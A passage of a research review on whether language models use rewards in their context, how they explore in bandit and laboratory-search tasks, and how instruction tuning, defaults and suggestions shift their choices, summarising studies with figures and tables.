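where $\tau$ controls how strongly the scores affect the weights. These weights are always positive. With two attempts that scored 1 and 0, and $\tau = 1$, the failed attempt still receives 27 per cent of the weight. A learner of this kind would be more likely to repeat a failure after seeing it than if the failure had been left out, which is what Kwon and colleagues observed. A real transformer has many layers and could learn to move away from bad attempts, so this is only a possible explanation.

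Kaneko and Baldwin also looked for this behaviour in existing models. They put eight scored outputs in the context and measured how much this changed the probability of each one. On a task based on school mathematics problems, the rank correlation between an output's score and the change in its probability was 0.61 for Llama 3 8B and 0.74 for Llama 3 70B. On a reading comprehension task, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.71.

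Shuffling the scores reduced the correlation to about zero. If this second correlation was with the true scores, the drop indicates that the models used the displayed numbers. A model that followed the displayed numbers would have kept a high correlation with the shuffled scores. The order of the examples may also have affected the result, because the prompts listed them by score, with the highest last.

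A rank correlation measures whether higher scores go with larger changes, not how large the changes are, so these results are compatible with the small effects that Kwon and colleagues found.

Song and colleagues examined the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, the units that each compute their own attention weights. In 597 of 2,048 heads (29 per cent), the head's attention to an earlier response was significantly correlated with that response's reward, while about 5 per cent of heads would be expected to show this by chance. Some heads attended more to successes and others more to failures. This shows that the model contains information about which responses were good or bad, but we cannot determine from a correlation how these heads affect the output.

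### Feedback from laboratory experiments

The same question has practical importance in biology, where experiments can be slow and expensive. In a CRISPR screen, researchers use gene editing to disturb many genes and look for hits, the genes that cause a particular effect when disturbed. An agent that learns from each round of results could find more hits with fewer tests.

In *BioDiscoveryAgent*, Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024) built an agent that chooses genes for such experiments. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was on average 21 per cent better at finding relevant genes than Bayesian optimisation, a family of statistical methods that update a prediction after each result and use it to choose the next test. However, language models are trained on a great deal of text about biology, which could explain the advantage even if the agent learned nothing from the results.

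Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether the agent used its past results by shuffling them among the genes it had already tried. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. On a dataset about the immune signalling protein interleukin-2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 hits with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. Random choice would have found about 23. Across all five datasets, the totals were 265 hits with true results and 270 with shuffled ones. Shuffling also made little difference for smaller open models.

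The results did contain information that a better learner could use. Gupta and colleagues gave two statistical methods the small language models' internal representations of the genes, so that the methods started with comparable knowledge. The better of the two beat the language-model agent in nine of ten comparisons. On the interleukin-2 data, one of the methods found 148 hits, while a Qwen-2-7B agent found 33.

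Later work reached a different conclusion. According to Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, Wainrib and colleagues (2026) also randomised the results and found that sufficiently capable models benefited substantially from the true results. Edwards and colleagues ran their own test on 20 CRISPR screens, with ten rounds of 100 genes each. They removed the results instead of shuffling them, leaving only the list of genes already tried.

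The main measure is the number of hits relative to random choice. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.71 with results and 4.38 without. GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 4.00 with results and 3.65 without. Every language model in the comparison did better with results but kept most of its performance without them.

Edwards and colleagues also trained a transformer called AssayFormer on 1,349 earlier screens. Like DPT, it uses many past tasks with known answers to learn how to act on a new record. It has only about 4.4 million parameters but scored 4.83, slightly above the 4.81 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best language model in the test. AssayFormer did relatively poorly without feedback and gained much more from it than the language models did. In the fourth round of one screen, it found 11 hits with the earlier results and 7 without them.

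The best system combined both kinds of model and scored 5.67. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the genes for the first three rounds, when general knowledge of biology was most useful, and AssayFormer chose them for the other seven.

### What could reconcile the results

Differences in capability probably explain part of the dispute in biology. Gupta and colleagues and Wainrib and colleagues both randomised the results, so their choice of control does not explain why they disagree. Edwards and colleagues used newer models than Gupta and colleagues, but also ran twice as many rounds and removed the results instead of shuffling them, so better models alone cannot account for their positive finding. Among the smaller models in the programming experiments, capability made no visible difference to the use of rewards. GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B each had two reward-sensitive pairs out of 60.

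How much a model can work out without the reward seems at least as important. It can find evidence of a program's quality in the program itself, and it can use what it has read about a gene when given the gene's name. In these cases, false or missing rewards did little damage. An arbitrary label or an unpublished abstract gives the model much less information, and improvement depended on the rewards in those cases.

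The prompts differed as well. In ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues listed a reward after every action, while Kwon and colleagues gave the total for each episode, which does not show which actions earned the points. Song and colleagues also included as many earlier attempts as the context could hold, whereas Kwon and colleagues included at most ten, drawn at random. Kwon and colleagues also tried prompts that told the model to explore, exploit or reason about the rewards, and report that these made little difference.

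Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. In the Game of 24, a puzzle counts as solved if any of the 50 attempts succeeds, so a method can do well by producing varied attempts even if the typical attempt stays poor. Kwon and colleagues compared average rewards, which rise only if typical attempts get better.

A more decisive experiment would give a large current model options with no prior meaning and a fixed history, then change only the rewards. Monea and colleagues came close by using arbitrary labels, but their models had about 8 billion parameters and each built its own history. Kwon and colleagues fixed the history, but they used programs, which a model can judge by reading.

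## How models explore without special training

An agent that makes its own choices learns only from the options it tries, so it has to explore as well as use rewards well. In the earlier example, where one option gives a reward 60 per cent of the time and four others 40 per cent, a greedy agent permanently abandons the best option after a single failed try in about 35 per cent of runs. In other runs, it abandons the best option later. For example, if the best option has given one reward in three tries, its average is 0.33, and the agent can then stay permanently with a worse option whose average settles near 0.4.

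### Suffix failures in GPT-4

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave this problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* They counted suffix failures, runs in which the agent never chooses the best option again after some round. In simulations of 100 rounds, the greedy algorithm never chose the best option during the second half in 48 per cent of runs, compared with 2 per cent for UCB and 1 per cent for Thompson sampling.

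Total reward is a poor measure in such short runs. GPT-4 with the most basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB over 100 rounds, although half of its runs were suffix failures. The other runs found the best option early and stayed with it. In a 500-round test, more than 60 per cent of GPT-4's runs with this prompt were suffix failures, and its average reward was well below that of the standard algorithms.

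The researchers combined five two-way choices into 32 prompt designs. The prompt described either buttons or advertisements, and it hinted at the need to explore or did not. It gave the history as a raw list or as a summary of the number of tries and the average reward for each option. The model had to name one option or give a probability for each, with or without writing out its reasoning first. Because GPT-4 was expensive to run, the researchers tested it on only some of these designs, with ten runs of 100 rounds each.

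| Agent | Suffix failures (% of runs) | Greedy choices (% of rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50 | 52 |
| GPT-4, hint only | 70 | 59 |
| GPT-4, summary only | 60 | 99 |
| GPT-4, written reasoning only | 50 | 78 |
| GPT-4, all three | 30 | 93 |
| GPT-4, all three, with a repeated request to reason | 0 | 69 |
| Greedy choice | 48 | 100 |
| UCB | 2 | 76 |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 62 |

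Only the prompt that asked for reasoning at both the start and the end worked. The researchers added the second request because GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when asked only at the start. Asking for probabilities also prevented suffix failures, where the model never chooses the best option again after some point, but GPT-4 then chose all five options about equally often and never settled on the best one.

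With only the summary, GPT-4 was almost perfectly greedy. It chose the option with the highest average, without allowing for how few tries the other averages were based on. The hint prompted it to try other options, and writing out its reasoning let it weigh each option's average against its number of tries.

This account of the three ingredients fits the table, but the experiment did not test each of them properly. No GPT-4 run used the summary and reasoning without the hint. Krishnamurthy and colleagues removed the summary from the successful prompt in 40 runs of 200 rounds. Suffix failures rose from 3 to 12 per cent, a difference of about four runs, but the median reward was higher without the summary. Their conclusion that the summary is essential therefore has weak support. There is some separate evidence for the hint, since *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models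 not told to explore often commit early to worse options.

A model may commit to an option too early because it misjudges the averages in its record, because it never tries to explore, or because it tries to but picks options that provide little new information. A summary of the record helps only with the first problem, and a hint to explore helps only with the second.

### Poor statistics

In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested how well models judge averages when they don't have to explore. They gave models a finished record of five options and asked which had the highest average so far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often answered wrongly, especially when the record was long or the top two averages were close. GPT-5-mini answered correctly every time.

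Early models therefore failed partly because they handled statistics poorly, a problem that newer models have overcome in simple bandits. It remains in contextual bandits, where the best option depends on information that changes every round and a short list of averages cannot summarise the record. In a text version of this problem, GPT-5.2 did worse than linear regression, which found the best option about 70 per cent of the time even though the rewards did not follow the straight-line relationship it assumes.

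Harris and Slivkins also tested exploration by itself, in problems with too many options to try them all. The model suggested a few candidates, such as titles for a paper's abstract, and an ordinary bandit algorithm then chose among them. The model's suggestions were much better than those of simple baselines. This shows that a model's general knowledge can narrow a search, but the bandit algorithm still decided how often to try each candidate.

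With a summary and very simple rewards, even small recent models explore adequately. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options labelled with random strings such as "f4tjo5". Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B had about the same regret as UCB, while OLMo 3.1 32B had two to three times as much. The rewards in this comparison had no noise, so trying each option once was enough to identify the best. Meaningful labels changed the results considerably, but that effect has more to do with wording than with exploration.

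Models also fail to explore when every query returns an exact score, so misjudged averages cannot explain these failures. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, built three search tasks of this kind. In one, the model explores a tree of hidden scores and can query only points next to those it has already seen. Some branches start well and then stop improving, while others start badly but lead to the highest scores. The researchers compared the models with a rule a few lines long, which picks the next point at random but favours points that follow a high score.

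After 36 queries, GPT-5 had reached 58 per cent of the best possible score and the simple rule 94 per cent. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77 per cent and the rule 97 per cent. GPT-5 ran without its reasoning mode here, but turning that mode on lowered the smaller GPT-5-mini's score after 36 queries from 67 to 53 per cent. The researchers designed these tasks so that committing early leads to low scores, so the gap may be smaller in problems where choices that look good early usually turn out well.

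They also split the same number of queries among several independent runs and kept the best result. They proved that on these tasks splitting cannot beat the best possible single run, yet it improved the models' scores. Each new run starts without the earlier results in its context, so those results may have been hurting the model's performance.

### Comparisons with human players

Psychologists distinguish random exploration, which is unpredictable choice, from directed exploration, which favours options the player knows little about. Thompson sampling is close to the former and UCB to the latter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, measured both in people and models by fitting one formula to their choices:

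$$P(a_t=k)=\frac{e^{\beta\,(Q_k+\phi S_k+\rho I_k)}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,(Q_i+\phi S_i+\rho I_i)}}.$$

$Q_k$ is the estimated reward of option $k$, $S_k$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $I_k$ is 1 if the player chose option $k$ last time and 0 otherwise. A low $\beta$ means more random choice, a high $\phi$ means more directed exploration, and a high $\rho$ means more repetition.

Suppose option A has an estimate of 50 with an uncertainty of 2, and option B has an estimate of 48 with an uncertainty of 10. If we leave out repetition and set $\beta = 0.17$ and $\phi = 0.88$, close to the values for human players, the player chooses B 70 per cent of the time. With $\phi = 0$, this falls to 42 per cent.

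In the simpler experiment, each game had two options with fixed averages and lasted ten rounds. Models without reasoning chose more randomly than the 45 human players and used directed exploration less. Reasoning brought most models closer to human levels, and OpenAI's o3-mini used directed exploration more than the humans did. These differences had little effect on the results, since regret differed by about one wrong choice per game.

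The harder experiment had four options whose averages drifted over 300 rounds, so an option that started out poor could become the best. A good player has to recheck options from time to time. The models did not do this effectively, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 the fitted $\phi$ was negative, meaning they avoided uncertain options. The 31 human players had the lowest regret. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came fairly close to the humans and did better than the standard algorithms, but those algorithms assume fixed averages.

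Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, found a more favourable result. They used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but lose money in the long run because of occasional penalties. All five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the better decks more often than the 120 human players did, and four of the five came close to the UCB algorithm.

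These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. The decks did not change during the game and two of them were equally good, so a player lost nothing by settling early on either one. Li and colleagues also found that the models chose the option with the highest estimated value more consistently than people did. This is an advantage when payoffs are fixed but not when they drift.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes the same consistency as a weakness. Its models explored little, whether one of two options gave a reward 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, or both did so 25 per cent of the time. This did not reduce their expected reward when the options were equal, but the models had no way to establish that they were. Raising the temperature makes a model's output more random without directing it towards the options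 whose rewards are most uncertain. In this study, it made the choices look different but did not change the underlying strategy. Zhang and colleagues also found no systematic effect of temperature.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) compared models with 29,493 human players in Little Alchemy 2, a game with a very large number of possible actions. Players combine elements such as water and fire to create new ones, and only 3,452 of 259,560 combinations work. Most models did worse than people because they decided too early, according to the summary in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026).

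### Stated and actual exploration

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared models' written reasoning with their choices, because choices alone don't show whether a model set out to explore. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three Chinese models on seven sets of finished experiments. One set covered 1,728 versions of a chemical reaction that differed in ingredients, concentrations and temperature. In each of ten rounds, the model received all results so far and proposed the next few experiments.

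The reasoning mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of cases. A second language model scored how strongly each passage of reasoning favoured exploring. These scores did not correlate with how unusual the proposed experiments were or how much they differed from earlier ones, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground the experiments covered.

The models stayed close to what they had already tried. Their proposals resembled earlier experiments more closely than did the proposals of any statistical method in the comparison, except one that deliberately changes a single component of the best result so far. Explicitly telling the models to explore did not change any of the measures. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models intend to run informative experiments but lack the ability to find them. They attribute this to "context-stickiness", a tendency to choose options close to whatever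 is in the context.

When nearly all the reasoning mentions exploration, the scores vary little, and this alone would weaken a correlation. But it cannot explain the whole result, because the correlation became positive once the models had a tool that supplied statistical estimates with their uncertainties. The correlation grew stronger when the researchers also removed the past results from the prompt, and the agents then explored about as much as Thompson sampling.

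Removing the history is the most direct test of context-stickiness, but it also made the agents depend on the tool, which can recommend uncertain candidates. Some of the added exploration may therefore come from the tool's statistical method. Removing the history did not clearly improve overall results, since staying close to known successes can be a good strategy in some of these datasets.

Poor statistics had not disappeared either. A Bayesian learner's current estimate $p_t$ equals its own expectation of the next one,

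$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1} \mid D_t\,] = p_t,$$

where $D_t$ is the data so far. If it expected the estimate to rise, it would already have raised it. The models broke this rule by moving too far after each batch of results, so their high estimates tended to come down again later. They could read an average correctly and still give a few results too much weight.

### Newer models and laboratory measurements

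When measurements are noisy, an agent has to decide how often to repeat a test as well as what to test. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory in which a model could make 60 measurements to search 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters. Only 7 per cent of the candidates worked at all. A measurement typically missed the true value by about 7 per cent, so a good reading could be luck. At the end, the model named one candidate, and its score was that candidate's true value.

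The table shows how often each model repeated a measurement and how good its final choice was. The first landscape is artificial, and the second uses real data on the protein GB1, with the names scrambled so that models could not rely on memory. The best possible score is 8.76 in both. The simple rule tries small changes to its best candidate and repeats a fixed number of measurements.

| Agent | Repeats, artificial (%) | Score, artificial | Repeats, GB1 (%) | Score, GB1 |
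|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44 | 7.67 | 19 | 6.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75 | 7.62 | 63 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 7.69 | 11 | 4.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 7.70 | 92 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91 | 7.76 | 96 | 0.84 |
| Simple rule | 24 | 7.87 | 1 | 6.09 |

Karim and Keon gave the rule one advantage by setting its number of repeats afterwards to the value that worked best on each landscape. Even so, the weaker models failed seriously on GB1. DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates with its 60 measurements.

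Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 repeated so many measurements mainly because they ran out of new candidates to propose. A running summary of the readings changed their share of repeats by at most five percentage points, which suggests that trouble averaging the readings was not the cause. A list of ten untried candidates cut the share sharply and raised the GB1 scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points. As in the biochemical experiments, these models had trouble carrying out exploration, but here the obstacle was finding candidates that worked.

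Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, tested many candidates, but in 78 per cent of its runs on the artificial landscape it chose one it had measured only once. It made the statistical error of relying on single readings that were good by chance, and long reasoning did not prevent this. Replacing its last round with repeat measurements of its top candidates recovered only about a quarter of what it lost by choosing the wrong one.

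A model can also leave individual choices to an algorithm and decide only which algorithm to use. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, tested this with Claude Opus 5 on data from 36 protein experiments. A separate statistical model predicted the quality of each protein variant from 96 initial measurements and 96 more in each of six rounds. Opus 5 received reports on these predictions and could change the rule for choosing the next measurements.

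The score was based on how many of the best unseen variants appeared among the statistical model's top 96 predictions. It was 0.377 when Opus 5 controlled the rule for choosing measurements, 0.380 to 0.384 with fixed rules such as UCB, and 0.349 with random measurements and no changes by Opus 5. Opus 5's control therefore had no detectable benefit over a fixed rule. Opus 5 helped more by changing the statistical model, which raised the score from 0.383 to 0.406 when UCB was used to choose the measurements.

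It is uncertain how far these results apply to current frontier models, because developers have released stronger models since these tests. In 2024, GPT-4 had suffix failures in over 60 per cent of runs, but there is no reason to expect the same rate from a model that reads averages perfectly. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still had difficulty with exploration itself. GPT-6.1 Sol scored below the simple rule on the artificial landscape and slightly above it on GB1, though the GB1 difference is too uncertain to show that the model did better.

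Most of these tests also gave the models no tools, whereas agents in practical use can usually run code. Harris and Slivkins found that access to Python let GPT-4 outperform GPT-5.2 on a numerical contextual bandit. An agent could avoid many of the failures described here by writing and running its own bandit algorithm, if it recognises the task as a bandit problem.

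## Instruction tuning, biases and wording

Nearly all the models in those exploration experiments were instruction-tuned, so the results cannot show which habits came from the tuning. To find out, researchers give the same choices to a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

Instruction tuning might change choices for several reasons. It rewards single good answers, not exploration. It may also narrow the range of a model's outputs. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, explain this with a known result about reinforcement learning from human feedback. If training maximises a reward $r$ while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting version $\pi_0$, the ideal result is

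$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the base model picks the option with the best average 70 per cent of the time and a less familiar option 30 per cent. If the first option's reward is one point higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, the tuned model picks it 95 per cent of the time. Finally, tuning trains a model to follow requests, which could give the exact wording more influence over its choices. The comparisons below support some of these hypotheses better than others.

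### Risky choices before and after tuning

Many people prefer a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. If we divide both probabilities by four, the choice is between a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, and people tend to switch to the larger prize. Psychologists call this the certainty effect. The switch is inconsistent because dividing the value of both options by four cannot change which one is worth more.

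*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured how much more often models chose the smaller prize when it was certain. The score rose from 0.03 in the base version of Mistral 7B to 0.29 in the instruction-tuned version, and from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5, an older Google model. Tuned models were also more likely to judge an argument by whether its conclusion was believable instead of whether the argument was logically valid.

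A model that ignored the numbers would score zero, so a score near zero does not show that the base models reasoned well. The researchers also measured the two kinds of model differently, using the probabilities that base models assigned to listed answers and the answers that tuned models wrote.

Two years later, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found that tuning moved OLMo 7B's certainty score in the opposite direction, from 0.00 to −0.13. To see whether the instruction data caused this difference, they tuned OLMo and T5 on each other's instruction data as well as their own, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. Grouping by base model scored 0.10 on a measure of how cleanly a grouping separates the models, and grouping by instruction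 data scored 0.03. The measure runs from −1 to 1.

Both scores are low, so even the base model accounts for only part of the pattern. The result also concerns which biases a tuned model has, not how strong they are, so tuning could still reveal a tendency that the base model already had.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tested the effect of wording more directly in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They gave two pairs of models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, with prompts in a neutral, cautious or aggressive tone. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

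| Model | Cautious | Neutral | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |

The gap between the cautious and aggressive prompts was 10 points for the base version of Llama and 27 for the tuned one. For Qwen, the gaps were 20 and 29 points. Instruction tuning is partly meant to produce this sensitivity, because a user who asks for caution wants the model to act more cautiously. It causes trouble when the user did not intend the prompt's tone to affect the decision.

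The same researchers had the models choose between lotteries and fitted formulas for how much each model valued different sums. The best formula predicted 70 per cent of the choices of the base version of Llama and 94 per cent of those of the tuned version. For Qwen, the figures were 75 and 83 per cent. The tuned versions' choices were more predictable, which fits the idea that tuning narrows a model's outputs, but predictable choices can still be wrong.

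A small change to a problem can reveal that a model's sensible answer rested on little reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The $n$th toss adds $2^{-n} \times 2^n = 1$ dollar to the expected payout, so the expected payout is infinite. Yet people offer only small sums to play.

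The models appeared to share this caution. With some randomness in their outputs, 26 of the 28 made finite bids, and the median bid was $10. Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes its expected payout $21, and 26 models bid exactly that amount. Many of the models offered about twice as much for the limited game, even though it can never pay more than the original.

Instruction tuning lowered bids in 25 of 48 comparisons and raised them in five. But in 30 of 42 cases, it did not change the general way a model's bids responded to new rules. These comparisons used three pairs of Qwen3 models, and one pair may consist of two tuned models, because its supposed base version lacks the "Base" label the other two have.

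The 28 models include several from 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the pairs date from 2025. Companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, so outside researchers cannot make the same comparison for those.

### Tuning and choices that depend on a history

An agent's choices depend on earlier events, and tuning affects such choices differently from answers to isolated questions. Shapira and colleagues took 120 pairs of open models and used each model's probabilities for words such as "accept" and "reject" to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games. The games involved bargaining, persuasion, negotiation, and choices between cooperation and self-interest.

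The base model predicted people's choices better than the tuned model in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When both received identical plain text, the base model was still better about five times as often, so prompt format does not explain the difference. In the bargaining game, the tuned model predicted better in the first round (61 comparisons to 32), but the base model did from the second round on (82 to 4). Tuned models were also better at predicting choices in one-round games (57 to 14) and between lotteries (62 to 28).

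Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning moves a model's predictions from what people do towards what people approve of. In a one-round game the two are often similar. Over many rounds, people also bluff, retaliate and return favours, and raters might not reward a model for describing such behaviour. The experiment measured how models predict other players, not how they play themselves, but it suggests that tuning changes how a model uses the history of a game, which matters for any agent that acts on such a history.

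*CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, November 2026) compared four pairs of models that answered factual questions and could search Wikipedia first. It tested each model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows the results on a set of questions that mostly need a single fact.

| Model | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Searches per question before | Searches per question after |
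|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, base | 15.8 | 45.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, tuned | 21.8 | 41.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 25.5 | 48.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 30.9 | 41.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 2.1 | 17.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 12.7 | 28.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 12.6 | 44.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 29.0 | 32.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

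Before reinforcement learning, every instruction-tuned model scored higher than its base version, partly because it had already learned to put its answer in the required form. The smaller Qwen model used that form for 97 per cent of questions after instruction tuning, up from 53 per cent before. Reinforcement learning then taught the base models to use it too, and both Qwen base models ended up scoring higher than their tuned versions.

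The Llama results depended on which models kept searching. The 1B base model and the 3B tuned model both stopped, and each ended well behind the other model of its size. Instruction tuning therefore had no consistent effect on whether an agent kept searching. Each row describes a single trained agent, so chance during training may explain why some agents stopped.

### Learning values relative to neighbouring options

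An agent that has learned which of two options is better may later have to choose between options it has never compared. It then needs an estimate of each option's reward, not just a record of which one was better. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested such choices in 1,200 simulated experiments, with five bandit tasks and four instruction-tuned models.

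One task had eight slot machines in four fixed pairs. The machines in the first pair paid $15 and $18 on average, those in the second $21 and $24, and so on up to $36. After each choice, the model saw what both machines in the pair had paid. In the final test, it had to choose between machines from different pairs, without further feedback.

Consider the choice between the $18 machine and the $21 machine. The second pays more, but during training it almost always lost to its neighbour, while the $18 machine almost always won. Hayes and colleagues describe a model's learning by mixing absolute and relative value:

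$$v = (1-\omega)\,x_{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x_{\text{rel}}.$$

Here $x_{\text{abs}}$ places a payout on a scale from the lowest in the whole task (0) to the highest (1), and $x_{\text{rel}}$ does the same within the pair. If we ignore the noise in the payouts, the $18 machine has an absolute value of 0.14 and a relative value of 1, while the $21 machine has an absolute value of 0.29 and a relative value of 0. A learner with $\omega = 0$ correctly prefers the $21 machine. If $\omega = 0.26$, the $18 machine is valued at 0.37 and the $21 machine at 0.21, so the learner prefers the $18 machine. Any $\omega$ above one eighth causes this mistake.

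The average estimate of $\omega$ was 0.13 when the prompt only listed the payouts and 0.26 when it also stated which machine had paid more. In the task with eight machines, a perfect player would choose the machine with the higher relative value in 62.5 per cent of the final choices. The models did so in 72 per cent with the plain list and 93 per cent with the comparisons. Across all five tasks, adding the comparisons raised accuracy during training from 75 to 82 per cent but lowered it in the final test from 77 to 73 per cent. A harness that adds such comparisons to the prompt could therefore make an agent worse at choices it has not faced before.

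This bias can also occur without instruction tuning. Gemma 7B, a base model from Google, chose the machine with the higher relative value 61 per cent of the time with the plain list, close to the ideal rate, but 91 per cent of the time with the comparisons. Hayes and colleagues did not test a tuned version of Gemma, so we don't know whether tuning would have strengthened or weakened the bias.

The prompts also told the models not to explain their choices. In earlier work by the same researchers, asking models to estimate each option's payout before choosing almost eliminated the bias. Models that reason before answering might make these estimates without being asked, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026.

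### Human-like choices with a shorter memory

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 110 people. Each player chose between two options for 100 rounds and saw both payoffs every time, so players did not need to explore.

In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky option had a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1 point and a 10 per cent chance of losing 10. The risky option loses 0.1 points on average, but people chose it 71 per cent of the time, as if they gave too little weight to the rare loss. Models chose it 74 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model and how the prompt presented the history. When Horowitz and Plonsky reversed the signs, making the risky option slightly better on average, both people and models mostly avoided it.

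The order of the choices shows that the similarity is superficial. After a rare loss, the models avoided the risky option for one round, then chose it almost as often as before. The loss affected people for much longer. Its effect on them was weakest about three rounds later, then grew again and peaked after 12 to 15 rounds.

A rule that picks whichever option paid more in the last round matched 78 to 91 per cent of the models' choices, averaged over four tasks, and 67 per cent of people's. This rule is enough to produce the apparent bias. In the first task, the risky option pays more in nine rounds out of ten, so a player that looks only at the last round will usually choose it.

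The models could answer with only a single letter, so they had no space to calculate an average. Akke and colleagues found a related tendency in 2026 models such as GPT-5.4, which gave too much weight to each new batch of laboratory results. That was a different task, and the one-round pattern does not appear to have been tested on models of that generation.

### Defaults, suggestions and phrasing

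A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. A common nudge is to mark one option as the default. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested nudges on eight models with a game that psychologists had already used with people. The player chooses one of several baskets, each with unknown numbers of different prizes, and can spend points to look at part of a basket before choosing.

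In some games, the player could accept a default basket immediately. This option raised the share of people who chose that basket from 51 to 88 per cent. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it almost every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 33 to 99 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about 90 per cent of the time, close to the human rate.

The default was the basket with the most prizes, so accepting it was usually a good decision. GPT-4o's average earnings rose from 163 to 180 points, and people's from 161 to 175. Accepting a default is risky when it comes from someone with other interests, such as a shop that preselects an expensive delivery option.

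Suggestions gave clearer evidence of harm. At the start of some games, the software recommended a random basket and revealed its largest number of prizes. People took the suggestion 37 per cent of the time and the models between 62 and 99 per cent. GPT-4o earned 171 points without a suggestion, about as much as people did, but less than 160 with one, while people's earnings hardly changed. When the suggestion came only after the player had chosen, most models accepted it more often than people did, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini accepted it less often. Asking the models to reason first or showing them games played by people did not remove their sensitivity to nudges.

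Cherep and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback contributes to this, because it can teach models to agree with users. Their comparison included no base models, so their explanation remains untested.

Sensitivity to nudges is the only result here that has clearly been replicated in newer models. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) covers six leading models that operated a computer through its graphical interface. Both defaults and social cues, such as information about what other people chose, influenced the models. Reasoning made them less sensitive to defaults but more sensitive to social cues.

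In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) ran an online shopping experiment with three systems that choose among options without writing text. All three responded more to the nudge designed to work without reflection than to the one designed to prompt reflection. Earlier work had reported the opposite for agents that can reason. This fits the idea that reasoning changes which nudges work, although these systems also differ from ordinary language models in other ways.

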